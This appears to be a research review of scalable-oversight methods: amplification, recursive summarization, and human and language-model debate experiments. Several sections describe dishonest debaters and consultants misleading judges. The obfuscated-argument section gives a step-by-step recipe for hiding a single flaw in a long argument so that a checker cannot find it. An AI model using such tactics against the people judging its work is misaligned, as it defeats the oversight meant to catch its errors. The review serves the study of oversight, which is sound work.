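The researchers also chose puzzles that a computer can solve, so that they could check the results easily. X learned by copying the team's answers, but for many real uses the researchers expect to train a reward model from the team's judgments and train X to maximize its reward. That training would push X toward finding errors in the reward model.

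The last simplification is in the choice of training questions. X has to practice on every kind of subquestion that H might ask, as well as on the questions people care about. This was easy to arrange in the puzzles because a permutation question splits into other permutation questions. In Christiano and colleagues' transit planning example, comparing two designs leads to subquestions about construction costs, waiting times and interest rates, and someone would have to make sure that X had practiced them all.

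Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, point out that each puzzle also had its own separately trained model. They proposed three projects in which one model would learn many kinds of split:

- The first would apply amplification to high-school mathematics problems written in ordinary language. A standard model trained on true answers got 76% right on familiar kinds of problem and 50% when the problems went beyond the training range, which left room for amplification to help.
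- The second would train a model on the internal steps of computer programs, which already divide large jobs into small ones.
- The third would let the system decide how much work a question deserves. It would answer easy questions in one pass and split up only those where a quick answer was likely to be wrong.

Evans and colleagues announced the projects in *Machine Learning Projects on IDA* (2019) and invited others to take them up, but were not working on the projects themselves. The announcement left the choice of data, model and objective open. Several of the ideas reappeared years later in language model research, usually outside the amplification loop.

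Evans and colleagues also warn in the proposal that X won't always be able to learn to give the team's answer directly. To multiply 384 by 19, a model could split the problem into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and keep splitting until only simple products remain. But a small network can't learn to multiply large numbers in one pass even from correct answers, so it won't learn to do it from its own answers. More generally, no network can compress every exponentially large tree of steps into a single pass. Their more hopeful comparison is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. Its network doesn't play perfect Go, but it captures enough of a very large search to be extremely strong.

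### How errors grow with depth

Suppose that each time the team combines two answers, it makes a mistake with probability 0.001, independently of everything else. Suppose also that both subanswers have to be right and that single lookups never fail. If X is right with probability a at one depth, the team is right with probability 0.999 × a² at the next. A question with d rounds of splitting takes 2^d - 1 combining steps, so the team answers it correctly with probability 0.999^(2^d - 1).

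The figures below illustrate this formula. They are not measurements from the experiment.

| Depth | Combining steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 7 | 99.3% |
| 6 | 63 | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Applying a permutation 64 times has a depth of six, where the loss is still small. Four more levels would make a reliable system usually wrong, even if each step were just as accurate. The puzzles were therefore too shallow to provide much evidence about the depths that hard real questions might need.

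Christiano and colleagues saw the beginning of this pattern in permutation powering. At each depth, the team was slightly less accurate than X was at the depth below, because the team needed several correct answers from X. X was in turn less accurate than the team it imitated. The formula leaves out this second loss of accuracy, so a trained model could do worse than the table suggests.

A trained model could also do better than the team it learns from. If the team's mistakes are random, X can learn the pattern in the correct answers and ignore the noise, much as the digit classifier in the earlier debate study became more accurate than the debates it learned from. Richard Möhn tested this with the 2018 system. The plan in *Announcing the Farlamp project* was to make the overseer fail some of the time and measure how often the whole system failed, first with the original kind of training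 and then with reinforcement learning. Christiano funded the work. In runs with a tiny model on easy puzzles, X did become more reliable than the faulty team that trained it. Möhn found this encouraging but said the runs yielded few insights, partly because of mistakes in the experiments. Möhn left alignment research in 2020, and the published runs cover only the original kind of training.

Consistent mistakes are worse than random ones. If X has a misconception, every copy of X shares it, and the team passes it on to the next version as a training answer. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which this can happen. A small model trains on its own answers to increasingly hard problems, with no H to split them. Each round relies on the model's ability to solve problems slightly harder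 than those it has already learned.

For addition with the digits written in reverse order, the model started with numbers of up to 16 digits and added one digit per round. It reached nearly perfect accuracy at 100 digits without any filtering of its answers. For multiplication and finding paths through mazes, the same procedure failed because errors accumulated from round to round. It worked once Lee and colleagues filtered the answers by length and by majority vote. Whether errors fade or build up seems to depend on the task, and a simple filter can be enough to make the procedure work.

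### When voting helps

Voting can also stop errors inside a long calculation. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where you move a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, they made a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt contained only the current position, the previous move and a description of the strategy.

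For each move, the system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the correct one gets k votes ahead first with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 - p)/p)^k). When p is 0.999 and k is 3, the vote fails about once in a billion steps. At that rate, the answer to the depth-10 question in the table would be wrong about one time in a million instead of 64% of the time. The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a slightly larger lead.

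The system made every move without an error, but one move took 18 rounds of voting, a sign that mistakes were not completely independent. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning that could lead several calls to the same mistake.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes a puzzle where this approach breaks down much sooner. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n pieces in a row have to change places by sliding and jumping. With 12 pieces on each side, the solution takes only 168 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini was almost always right on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. On those moves the wrong answer is likely to win the vote, and adding votes makes that more likely. Each move was also given to a separate call, so no later call could go back and correct a mistake.

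Their remedy was to give the model a little more context at difficult moves. When the first votes disagreed, o4-mini planned eight moves ahead from the current and previous positions, and the system chose among those plans by vote. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. This raised the largest puzzle o4-mini could solve from 11 pieces a side to 13. The method also resembles the third project of Evans and colleagues, since it uses extra computation only where a quick answer looks doubtful.

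Different models mostly found different moves difficult, so a mixed group might catch mistakes that copies of one model would all make. Basic amplification sends every subquestion to copies of the same X, the arrangement most exposed to shared errors.

### Summarizing whole books

OpenAI's first large attempt at recursive decomposition with a language model put people back into the process. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize novels that averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarized each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. At each level, people wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, which they could do without reading the book. Collecting the same feedback on whole books would have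 cost more than 50 times as much per example.

The test used 40 popular books published in 2020, after the model's training data ended. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for more than 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%, scores that human summaries also sometimes received. Its summaries were much worse on average than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

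Errors built up as summaries were combined into higher-level ones. The summaries of whole books got significantly lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, and training at the higher levels was difficult. A model trained only on the first group of passages and the summary that combined them did about as well as one trained on all levels. The last large model that Wu and colleagues trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. One likely reason is that each round of training changed the lower-level summaries, so at higher levels the model kept receiving text unlike what it had trained on.

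Some errors came from splitting the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the model reported a proposal of marriage. The rest of the chapter shows that it was an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage. Human raters couldn't reliably catch such mistakes in higher-level summaries, because they compared each summary with the text it summarized and not with the book. A detail that seems trivial in chapter two but solves the murder in chapter thirty would be lost in the same way.

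Unlike the error in the formula, a misleading summary could occur even if the model performed every step perfectly, because no single step contained the information the model needed. Voting wouldn't help, since every vote would be based on the same passage.

The project also left out half of the amplification loop. Wu and colleagues never trained a model to summarize a whole book in one pass, because GPT-3 could read only about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time. The book project therefore provides evidence about splitting tasks and supervising the parts, but none about whether X can learn to do alone what the team can do.

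### Models that choose their own splits

In the experiments so far, the researchers decided how to divide the work. Recent language models can do this themselves. In a recursive language model, the main model writes a program that searches a long text, cuts it up and sends the pieces to other language model calls, instead of reading the text directly.

Models that were not trained to delegate can do it badly. *DAR* (2026), a study of how models reason about rules, compared a recursive setup with asking the model directly. When GPT-5.1 had to delegate, its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 12.5% on the Airline problems and from 69.2% to 11.4% on a set with numerical answers. On a task with two possible answers, GPT-5.1 did about equally well either way, and Qwen3-Coder improved from 59.1% to 69.7%. Amplification needs a team that does at least a little better than a single copy of the model, and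 GPT-5.1's team did not do better on any of the three tasks.

How a model first divides a task seems to matter a great deal. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) examined how models approached OOLONG, a test in which they must process many small items spread through a long text. Models often recovered from a bad first division, but starting with a good one still led to better results. Showing the model an example of successful delegation helped a lot, even when the example came from an unrelated task.

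Training can improve the splits further. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the main model on short tasks, then tested it on tasks two to 64 times longer. On OOLONG, it learned to send out short batches of items for labeling. It sent out more batches on longer texts, so each call received the kind of input it could already handle. An ordinary model that read everything itself often scored higher on the short training tasks but improved much less on the long ones.

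Some other ways of delegating worked on short tasks but failed on long ones. A system that could also call on helpers learned to have them read fixed portions of the text, or to write out long lists by hand. A way of splitting up a task can therefore look good in a small experiment only because the experiment is small.

These results are more encouraging about learned decomposition than anything available in 2018, but the training depended on known answers to check whether a split had worked. The 2018 loop didn't need answers to the hard questions because H supplied the splits, and on tasks without an answer key, a person would have to supply them. In most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the helpers couldn't delegate any further, so the results don't show what happens to accuracy over six or ten levels of delegation.

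## People in place of strong models

People's ability to split up a hard question, or to tell which side of a debate is right, depends more on people than on models. Researchers could therefore study both abilities before strong models existed by having humans play the AI systems too. Most of these experiments were exploratory and settled little. But *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a series of debates about physics puzzles in which dishonest debaters found a way to win that no rule change could stop, a problem that also affects amplification.

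### Why use people

Irving and Askell argued for all-human debates in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Two people play the debaters and a third judges, with no machine learning. This is a variant of the "Wizard of Oz" method in human-computer interaction research, where a person secretly plays the part of a machine.

Irving and Askell think debate amplifies judges' existing tendencies. Debaters will learn to point out a bias if judges give it up when they hear about it, but to confirm the bias if judges enjoy that. Experiments with people might show which kind of judge most people are, which better language models would not. The findings should also remain useful as training algorithms change, because human judges will stay the same. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train unusually good judges, much as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found amateurs who forecast world events better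 than many professionals.

People are poor substitutes in some ways, though. They are slow and expensive, and they get tired. One early debate, in which the debaters could take back their moves, lasted many hours. Most people have also had little practice at lying, and even those willing to lie may hesitate or sound nervous. Experimenters would have to train the debaters first to correct for this, and perhaps retrain them whenever the task changed.

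### One pixel of a cat or a dog

In the game on Irving and colleagues' website, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge sees a blank rectangle. One debater has to lie. The debaters talk to the judge and draw boxes on the blank image, and each can reveal one real pixel during the whole game.

Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice draws a thin box and says its center is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says the center is a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the box. Bob now needs another lie that fits everything he has said so far. The disagreement eventually narrows to a single pixel, which Alice reveals.

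The judge can also rely on claims about unrevealed pixels, which makes the limit of one pixel less restrictive. If Alice misstates a pixel's color, Bob can win by revealing that pixel, so if he chooses not to, the judge can take her word for it.

In informal games the honest player usually won, and Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie when both players knew the game well. They published no win rates. Irving and Askell later explained that they were wary of running a full experiment because a judge could pick the right player for a reason that might not apply to AI debaters. For example, the judge could ask both players to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds. The judge would probably pick correctly, because the honest player only has to look at the picture while the liar has to invent a whole one quickly.

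They also tried a few debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In one, the layperson who sat in misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, so didn't correct it. In the next, about how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. That judge and several people who later read the transcript all picked the honest debater. Two debates are very little evidence, but by 2022 Irving had also concluded that keeping the judge silent until the end was a mistake. He told Filan that judges need to ask questions and say what they currently think.

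### Many people, each with a small piece

Amplification relies on factored cognition, which means solving a hard problem by dividing it into pieces that people can work on without knowing the whole. The research nonprofit Ought studied this with people in place of copies of the model.

Goldhaber and Evans describe an early attempt, made with Ought's help, in *Solving math problems by relay*. In late 2018, 103 volunteers worked on 40 mathematical programming problems in ten-minute turns, each continuing from the previous person's notes and code. A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers solved four of the problems in a combined 48 hours of work.

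Problems averaged only about seven turns each, so many attempts ended early. But the longest chain had 41 people, who spent almost seven hours on one problem without solving it. A mistake in a single line of code remained until the end because nobody could find it in a ten-minute turn. On some problems, players spent their whole turn reading notes. One participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

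Goldhaber and Evans draw few conclusions, because the problems, the teams or the software could have been at fault. The relay also differed from amplification in that each player inherited the whole problem instead of a separate subquestion.

Ought (2020), in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, tested a closer match. An expert read a Roger Ebert movie review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes from the review. A second expert chose quotes to rebut them. Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim and its quotes, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

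Without any evidence, participants guessed right on 20 of 51 claims, which is no better than chance. With subclaims and quotes, the system accepted 11 of 49 claims, and 10 of those were true. It also rejected 14 true claims, so its accuracy was 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

This is weak evidence that the method works. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought chose the rule for combining their estimates after seeing the data. The 69% came from a rule under which roughly the most skeptical judge of any step could get the whole claim rejected. Two other settings gave 59% and 55%. Arguments with subclaims did not clearly do better than arguments with quotes alone, which reached 65%, so the experiment did not show that splitting arguments further helps.

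Some of the errors resembled one made by OpenAI's book summarizer, which mistook an invitation to dance for a marriage proposal. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, based on quotes that called them "kids" and "brats." Other parts of the review made clear that they were older, but no short quote did. The second expert could reply only with quotes, and so could not point out that something was missing from an argument.

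### Changing the rules until honesty wins

The physics debates began at OpenAI in 2019, where Irving had hired Beth Barnes to run experiments with people. Two debaters who understood a puzzle argued in front of a judge who did not. In one puzzle, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They were looking for rules that gave honesty a clear advantage, so a small improvement over a baseline would not have been enough.

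Whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win, the team changed the rules. The table lists five of these changes.

| How the dishonest debater won | New rule |
|---|---|
| Avoided direct answers and steered away from weak points | Each round narrows to one disputed claim, and the last round decides the debate |
| Made true claims that were misleading together | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
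| Switched between two meanings of a phrase | Debaters can question an earlier copy of their opponent |
| Kept asking the same question so that the debate never ended | Debaters pay part of their score to choose what to discuss next |
| Overstated probabilities, such as 99.99% when the honest answer was 98% | The score depends on how accurate the probabilities are |

The third change, cross-examination, lets a debater question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made a claim. Suppose a liar says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The liar claims three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10, and can count the 5 in whichever half the honest debater challenges. With cross-examination, the honest debater first asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy doesn't know which half the honest debater will challenge,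 so it can't adjust its answer. If it says no, the second half contains only one prime, 7. If it says yes, the liar has counted 5 twice.

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and Christiano suggest bringing in a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate. They also show that, in theory, cross-examination lets debate settle any question whose answer has an argument made of steps the judge can check, even if the argument is exponentially long. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

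### The obfuscated argument

The next dishonest strategy worked because real debaters have limits. The liar gives a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can locate. Both know the conclusion is wrong, but the honest debater can only say there must be a mistake somewhere. The liar replies that an opponent who knew of a mistake could point to it.

Suppose the argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false. An honest debater who has to guess which step to challenge will be right one time in a hundred. The other 99 times, the judge examines a true step and the liar wins.

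The judge can't simply distrust such arguments, because an honest one can look almost the same when a dishonest opponent claims it contains a mistake, challenges a step and fails. If a judge starts out thinking that a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain a single flaw, seeing one random step hold up should raise the judge's confidence that it is sound to only about 50.3%. Reaching 90% would take 89 checks, so the debate would save almost no work. Arguments whose conclusions can survive a few false steps are much easier to check. If at least ten of the 100 steps had to be false for the conclusion to be wrong, and it was wrong, 20 random checks would find a false step at least 90% of the time.

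Barnes and Christiano describe how to build an obfuscated argument. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true. The liar then asserts that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false and the second is true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. The honest debater doesn't know which assertion to attack. The liar can split both assertions again in a similar way, so seven rounds of splitting produce 128 steps, one of them false.

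In a debate about physics, the dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying. Barnes had run into the problem earlier while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from pipes. She was fairly sure that an argument based on Bernoulli's principle was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

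Honest arguments can be long. An expert often knows an answer from experience with many similar problems, which a layperson can't check, so the expert has to convince the judge with an argument built from simpler steps. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step. This problem could be worse for AI systems. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the form of a computation that people can check may be too long for an AI to write out, even when the AI's own version is short.

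### Why amplification has the same problem

In amplification, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is splitting a question in a way that leads to subquestions the model can't answer, which can happen without anyone being dishonest.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the debate version with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test shows that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose H, the person in amplification, asks the model X whether the number has a prime factor below some cutoff and whether it has one above that cutoff. X finds none in either range and answers no both times. H concludes that the number is prime, and X learns this false answer.

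If H splits the ranges further, nearly all of X's answers will be right, because nearly all the ranges contain no factor. X can look very reliable on the subquestions while the final answer is wrong. Voting among copies of X would not help, because none of them can find the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, since people can see that finding factors is hard. In general, though, an overseer may be unable to tell a bad way of splitting a question from a good one without checking the whole tree.

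### When a failure carries over to stronger systems

Irving and colleagues proved what debate can do under optimal play, where a debater always finds the flaw. In 2018 they worried about debaters who fall slightly short of that, and Irving and others had pointed out that optimal play can require too much computation. The physics debates showed that people can often create such situations on purpose, in ordinary language. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the problem is easy to model in theory, but that researchers first found it through experiments and still had no good solution.

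A negative result like this may apply to stronger systems more reliably than a positive one. To show that honesty always wins, researchers would have to rule out every dishonest strategy, including those no person has thought of. One winning dishonest strategy is enough to show that honesty can lose, and a stronger liar could use it too. Irving and Askell add that a negative result may be easier to believe because they expect alignment to get harder as AI systems improve.

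Stronger systems would also be better honest debaters and might find flaws that people miss. But the recipe gives the liar an advantage, because each extra round of splitting doubles the number of steps to search, to more than a million after 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues once suggested letting the debaters read each other's internal states. That would expose deliberate lies but not this flaw, because the liar doesn't know where it is either.

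Other negative results are better evidence about the participants than about the method. The expert debate that went wrong might have gone well if the judge had been able to ask a question. Some of the first paid judges in the physics debates were inattentive, so the team began screening judges. The relay programmers might have improved with practice.

The obfuscated argument is more convincing because the method for constructing it doesn't depend on any human weakness. But Barnes and Christiano did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws in their physics arguments. If better physicists could find those flaws quickly, the examples would be weaker evidence of a general problem.

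The result also depends on the rules and the questions. Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, avoids the problem if small changes in the probabilities of individual steps don't greatly change the conclusion. In a debate about a short story that the judge hasn't read, one quotation may be enough to expose a lie.

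## Making the judge weaker than the debaters

Questions about short stories became the standard test of debate in 2022. Researchers show the story to the debaters but keep most or all of it from the judge. Debate helped judges considerably once they couldn't read any of the story.

Debate helped much less when judges could see everything but were less capable than the debaters, and in some of those experiments it made their judgments worse. The newest studies, from 2026, suggest that the benefit depends on whether the judge can recognize and use what the debaters add. They also cast doubt on using a weak language model in place of a human judge.

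### Three ways to create a gap

Experimenters have three common ways to set a task that the judge can't do alone:

- They can hide a text from the judge, who then lacks information.
- They can use a smaller or older language model as the judge, which then lacks skill and perhaps knowledge.
- They can ask people questions that require expertise they don't have.

The third approach comes from sandwiching, a type of experiment that the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. It uses a model that is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then check the result. The non-experts play the part of humanity supervising a superhuman system, so researchers can study this kind of supervision before such a system exists.

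*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) builds a research program around this idea. Researchers test an oversight method with non-experts, measure how well it works, then revise it and repeat. In the first experiment, people answered two sets of hard questions after talking with a language model, and an answer key took the place of the experts. The method worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well." The experiment is closer to consultancy than to debate because the model had no opponent, although nobody told the model which answer to defend.

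### Reading questions without the story

The reading experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The stories are obscure and fictional, so general knowledge is little help.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for one right and one wrong answer to each question. An argument could have up to 500 characters and three short quotations. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the story, too little time to read it. They did worst with the story alone and best when they also had the quotations. Adding the arguments brought no further improvement.

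One possible reason was that the two arguments did not respond to each other. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a rebuttal to each argument. They also chose their 16 judges more carefully and gave them five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw only the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the arguments were right 72.8% of the time before the rebuttals and 72.2% after them. These differences were not significant.

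Both studies were difficult tests of debate. The judges in the comparison group saw quotations that writers for both sides had picked, so they already had much of the evidence a debate would have produced. These quotations are like the pixels that debaters reveal in the pixel game, and only the debaters' added commentary failed to help. The judges could also search the story themselves, and their main limitation was time.

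Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story at all. They chose questions that most people had answered wrongly after 45 seconds with the story but everyone had answered correctly with unlimited time. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters per turn, and the software marked each quotation as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. The average was -0.89 in debates between people and -1.24 in consultancies with people. A judge who stopped immediately at 50-50 would score -1, so the consultancy judges would have done better on average by doing that.

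Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). They saw an average of 3.5% of the story in debates and 5.8% in consultancies. Michael and colleagues think an opponent makes claims more informative, because a judge can give some credit to a claim that the other side fails to refute.

With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, debate's advantage disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. They detected GPT-4's dishonest consultancies 87% of the time, compared with 60% for people, so they had less need of an opponent to expose the lies.

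In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge had failed to get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant. More skilled experts should make the first kind of mistake rarer and the second more common, which would favor debate. But Michael and colleagues warn that their dishonest debaters may have missed winning strategies too, in which case 84% is too optimistic.

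The comparison between debate and consultancy was also not fully controlled. Debates began in February 2023, but the team didn't develop consultancy until June, and the participants changed over time.

### Models as debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and got a clearly positive result. In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the debate used the one that a model without access to the story rated most persuasive. The judges, some human and some models, could not see the story. The model judges were otherwise about as capable as the debaters.

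| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The best model judge reached 92.5% when it could read the story itself, so debate closed most of the gap.

Khan and colleagues also tested the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They made 20 debaters of varying strength from four models and gave each one two Elo ratings, one for debates in which it argued for the right answer and one for debates in which it argued for the wrong answer. The difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the expected win rate. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters, so judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because the extra persuasiveness helped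 dishonest consultants more than honest ones.

This is good evidence for the claim in a setting that favors honesty. Software checked every quotation. Khan and colleagues point out that without that check, a liar could invent a different story. The models had also been through training that encourages honesty, which may have made them worse liars than a system that had learned to deceive.

Human judges were no more accurate when they could ask the debaters questions. This surprised Khan and colleagues, and Irving had concluded from the earlier experiments with people that judges need to ask questions. Perhaps questions matter less when the judge only lacks a passage from a story, because a good quotation can supply the passage without further explanation.

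### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these gains depended on the hidden text. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters. In three of the nine sets of questions, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was usually a weaker model.

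Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. The table shows the more demanding comparison, with the judge answering alone, for text-only questions.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No gain | Debate was worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate was better | Debate was slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate was better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
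| Gemini Pro 1.5, same as the debaters | Debate was better | Debate was worse |

When the judges could see everything the debaters could, only the tests with the two mid-strength judges resembled the intended use of debate, and debate helped one of those judges a little. Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 had nothing to gain from debaters that were copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results were also poor because companies train models extensively to answer questions directly but hardly ever to weigh two sides of a debate.

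When the article was hidden from the judge, debate never worked as well as giving the judge the article. Much of debate's benefit in reading experiments seems to come from debaters finding the relevant passages, and a judge who has the whole article doesn't need that help.

Kenton and colleagues also studied models that pick their own side, as they would in the original proposal. A consultant that chose its own answer convinced the judge equally often whether the answer was right or wrong. When a debater chose the answer and an opponent argued against it, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers, though slightly worse at accepting right ones. On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, these effects roughly canceled out in overall accuracy.

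In training, however, accepting a bad answer does more harm than rejecting a good one. If the judge rejects a good answer, the model misses a reward, but if the judge accepts a bad one, the model learns to produce more like it. A method could therefore provide a better training signal without raising the judge's overall accuracy.

### When the critic knows more than the judge

The experiments from 2022 to 2024 are now of historical interest, because their models were far weaker than current ones and often poor at both lying and judging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) used newer models and returned to tasks in which nothing is hidden from the judge. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of colored grids. Software can check the answers to both.

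One model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A second copy of the same model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than ordinary consultancy because the proposer never has to defend an answer it considers false.

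Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which weights how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones equally. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts them all, its accuracy is 80%, but its macro-F1 is only about 44% because it has caught none of the mistakes.

The table shows how much debate raised this score. The last two columns cover a sample of correct verdicts and show how often the judge worked through the problem itself instead of just summarizing what it had read.

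| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
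| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | -0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped three of the five pairs. Their judges became 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept wrong solutions, and they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The critic often gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which a program would fail.

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that distinguished the critic-judge pairs that benefited from those that did not. First, the critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was better than the judge at solving the problems but only about as good at recognizing correct solutions. Second, the judge had to treat the critic's statement as a claim to check. The gpt-oss judge instead checked far less often once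 a critic had spoken.

Whether debate helped depended on the difference in ability between the critic and the judge at the same task. Debate relies on the idea that judging an answer is easier than producing one, but this more obvious explanation does not account for why only some pairs benefited. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at finding them in all five pairs, including those in which debate achieved nothing.

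Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the paper acknowledges. The two conditions also held or failed together every time, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, so the size of the benefit also depended on wording.

In the successful pairs, judges who saw the critic's opinion ended up within three points of the critic's accuracy. This is useful if the critic is honest. But the critic was free to agree with the proposer, and nobody had trained it to win, so the experiment doesn't show how these judges would cope with a critic that had learned to mislead them.

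### Why rebuttals made no difference

Removing the rebuttals, so that judges saw only the solution and the critic's first statement, had no measurable effect on how well they did. In the successful pairs, these judges gave the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate 94% to 99% of the time. For labeling answers, Elasky and colleagues recommend a shorter procedure in which one model proposes an answer, another criticizes it once, and the judge decides. On the programming problems, a second independent consultant did not help as much as the critic, so the critic's benefit did not come simply from more computation.

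Earlier experiments had similar results. Kenton and colleagues found no significant change when they cut debates from three rounds to one. Parrish and colleagues had earlier found no benefit from adding rebuttals. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges were equally accurate after one turn and two, even when the debaters were trained to win.

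The main evidence on the other side comes from human judges. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong in the study by Michael and colleagues, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Those judges might have changed their minds if they had read another round, although judges who stop early may also be careless in other ways.

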